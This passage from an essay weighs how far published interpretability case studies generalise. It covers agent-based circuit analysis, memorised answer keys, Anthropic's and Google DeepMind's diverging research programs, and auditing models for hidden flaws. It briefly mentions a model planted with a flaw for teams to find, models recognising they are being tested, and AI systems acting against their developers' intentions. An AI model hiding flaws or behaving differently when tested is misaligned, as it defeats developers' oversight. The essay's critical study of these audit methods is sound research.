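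Haklay and colleagues studied a more ambitious use of published circuits as answer keys. They built an AI agent, based on Claude Opus 4.1, that works out what each part of a known circuit does. The agent looks at where a head attends, swaps activity between prompts, proposes three to five hypotheses and designs further experiments. GPT-5 then judges which published description best matches the agent's explanation. The descriptions come from six case studies. Four of these concern GPT-2 models, and two concern indirect object identification.

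The agent seemed competitive with the human experts, but so did a much simpler system that received a fixed set of results and wrote its descriptions in one pass, without designing any experiments. A score based on the final answer therefore couldn't show whether the agent's investigations helped. The score can also be inflated when there are few options. The date-range circuit has only two groups of components, so a judge who matched descriptions at random would be right about half the time.

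Haklay and colleagues found that some of the disagreements came from problems with the answer key. A published study labels head 2.6 in Pythia-160M a previous-token head, but the agent's experiments didn't consistently show that pattern. The researchers checked the head on 150 passages of varied text and found that the previous token got the most attention in only 42% of cases. (They left out the first token, which often attracts attention for unrelated reasons.) The label might still be fair for the sentences in the original study, but it doesn't describe what the head usually does on varied text.

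Another problem is that Opus 4.1 showed signs of having memorized the published findings for at least one task, and it could guess others from superficial clues. The indirect object circuit is probably the most discussed circuit, so recent training text will contain many descriptions of its Name Mover Heads. An agent can then report these heads without learning anything from its experiments. As a partial remedy, Haklay and colleagues propose a test that needs no answer key and checks whether components with the same supposed function can replace each other.

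Using published circuits as answer keys can carry their selection bias into later methods. Researchers publish the clean tasks, and others refine new methods until they do well on those tasks. These methods will tend to suit similar behavior, and their next successes will look like independent confirmation that models are full of it. A method has to be tested on something, and failing on the easy cases is a good reason to reject it, but passing on them is a much weaker reason to expect success elsewhere.

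### What one case can refute

Lindsey and colleagues offer their cases as existence proofs, which require far less evidence than generalizing from a few cases to most. For example, one real counterexample, however the researchers found it, is enough to refute the claim that language models never prepare a word before they reach it.

Perrigo uses the poem in this way, against the view, held "in at least some quarters", that language models are merely sophisticated autocomplete. The poem refutes that view if it means that a model chooses each word without preparing any later one. Developers do first train these models to predict the next word, but that is compatible with planning. The poem is also more convincing because it surprised the researchers, who, according to Anthropic, had set out to show that the model did *not* plan ahead.

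Lindsey and colleagues also argue that people should judge a new instrument by its discoveries, as they judge a microscope. On this view, the hard part of studying a model is often thinking of the right hypothesis, which researchers can then test with simpler tools. A method that leads them to the right hypothesis a quarter of the time could therefore be very useful. If every graph takes two hours, including the failures, one insight takes about eight hours of work, which is little compared with starting a research project from scratch.

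There is some historical support for studying individual cases before measuring how much a method can explain. *Tracing Thought in Language Models* begins with David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel, who spent hours in 1958 trying to make a neuron in a cat's visual cortex respond. It finally responded to the moving shadow from the edge of a glass slide, which led them to discover that such neurons detect oriented edges. They would have learned little by first calculating what share of neurons their equipment could explain.

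After their first findings, Hubel and Wiesel needed years of further work to establish how the visual cortex responds more generally. Similarly, the first person to see cells in a slice of cork did not show that all plants and animals consist of cells. Others showed that by examining many more organisms. The comparison with early instruments therefore supports publishing striking cases but not treating them as typical, because a striking case shows that something can happen without showing that it usually does.

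### From cases to research programs

The cases have also helped justify much larger plans. In April 2025, Amodei wrote that recent progress, especially on circuits and on testing models with interpretability tools, made him feel "on the verge of cracking interpretability in a big way". He said Anthropic was "doubling down" and aimed to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. He urged other companies to invest more and suggested that governments require companies to disclose their safety practices. He also argued that restricting chip exports to China could give interpretability more time to mature, though he supported these policies for other reasons too.

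Amodei's own figures show how much of that confidence comes from extrapolation. Anthropic had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, but he thinks even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. Thirty million is about 3% of a billion. The researchers had found a small number of circuits by hand, and he expects there to be millions. At one or two hours each, a million circuits would take one person 500 to 1,000 years of full-time work. Amodei knows this and says Anthropic is working on automation. His forecast therefore depends on methods continuing to improve quickly, and the published cases are evidence of how far those methods had come.

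A team at Anthropic deliberately gave a model a flaw and asked other teams to find it. Several did, some with the help of interpretability tools. This exercise is a more direct test of whether interpretability helps find flaws than an attribution graph of a model writing a poem, although a planted flaw may be easier to find than one that arises by accident.

Interpretability research can be worth funding even if the published cases are not typical. If success would be worth a hundred times the cost of the research, a 5% chance of success is enough to justify the expense. Anthropic makes an argument of this kind in its public summary, which describes interpretability as one of its "highest-risk, highest-reward investments". Amodei goes further and predicts that interpretability will become a reliable way to diagnose advanced models within five to ten years. Whether he is right depends on how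 well the methods will handle behavior that nobody has yet explained. Batson made a bolder prediction to Kahn in March 2025, that in "another year or two" researchers would know more about how models think than about how people do. His reason was that researchers can run any experiment they want on a model. That is a real advantage, but the results can still be complicated.

Other researchers drew nearly the opposite lesson. Neel Nanda, one of the field's founding figures, leads Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team. Introducing an interview with him, Robert Wiblin writes that Nanda now thinks the field's most ambitious vision is "probably dead" and sees no path to understanding deeply and reliably what AI systems are thinking. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, his team says that over the previous year it moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering and toward problems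 where it can measure progress on proxy tasks, which are measurable stand-ins for real safety goals.

*Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) describes the team's new approach, in which researchers start with the simplest methods, such as prompting a model or reading its written reasoning, and try something more complex only when those fail. They can still explore out of curiosity, but they set a time limit and use a proxy task to validate the work. Nanda cites Anthropic's work on whether Claude Sonnet recognizes that it is being tested. Simple steering, which adds a chosen direction to the model's activity, worked better there than complex methods.

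Nanda's team can accept that the Dallas and rabbit mechanisms are real, but they reject the step from such cases to a complete understanding. Under their new strategy, a clean circuit has to help with something that a simpler method can't do. This standard makes it easier to judge how typical the successes are, because researchers who choose a task in advance and report a score can't leave out the failures so easily.

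The standard has its own selection effect, however. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects that interpretability methods have extra overhead and must compete with methods that don't try to explain anything, so the work that survives is whatever beat the baseline, "not whatever produced understanding". If that is right, a pragmatic field could accumulate useful tools while learning little about how much of a model works like the Dallas graph.

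The two laboratories' decisions are weak evidence about who is right, because both had access to much the same published cases but they differ in their goals, skills and commercial interests. Amodei openly hopes that interpretability will give Anthropic an advantage over competitors, and Nanda's team chose its problems partly based on what it is comparatively good at.

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei listed interpretability among the main defenses against AI systems that act against their developers' intentions. He mentioned circuits that "orchestrate complex behavior like rhyming" and reported that Anthropic now uses interpretability techniques to audit new models before release. He argued that the unique value of looking inside a model is that one can, in principle, work out what it would do in a situation that nobody can test directly.

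This use depends more than any other on the studied cases being typical. If a circuit can change when two names swap places in a sentence, knowing how a model behaves in one situation may not reveal how it would behave in another. An auditor would need evidence that a circuit keeps working across a wide range of testable situations before relying on it where no test is possible.
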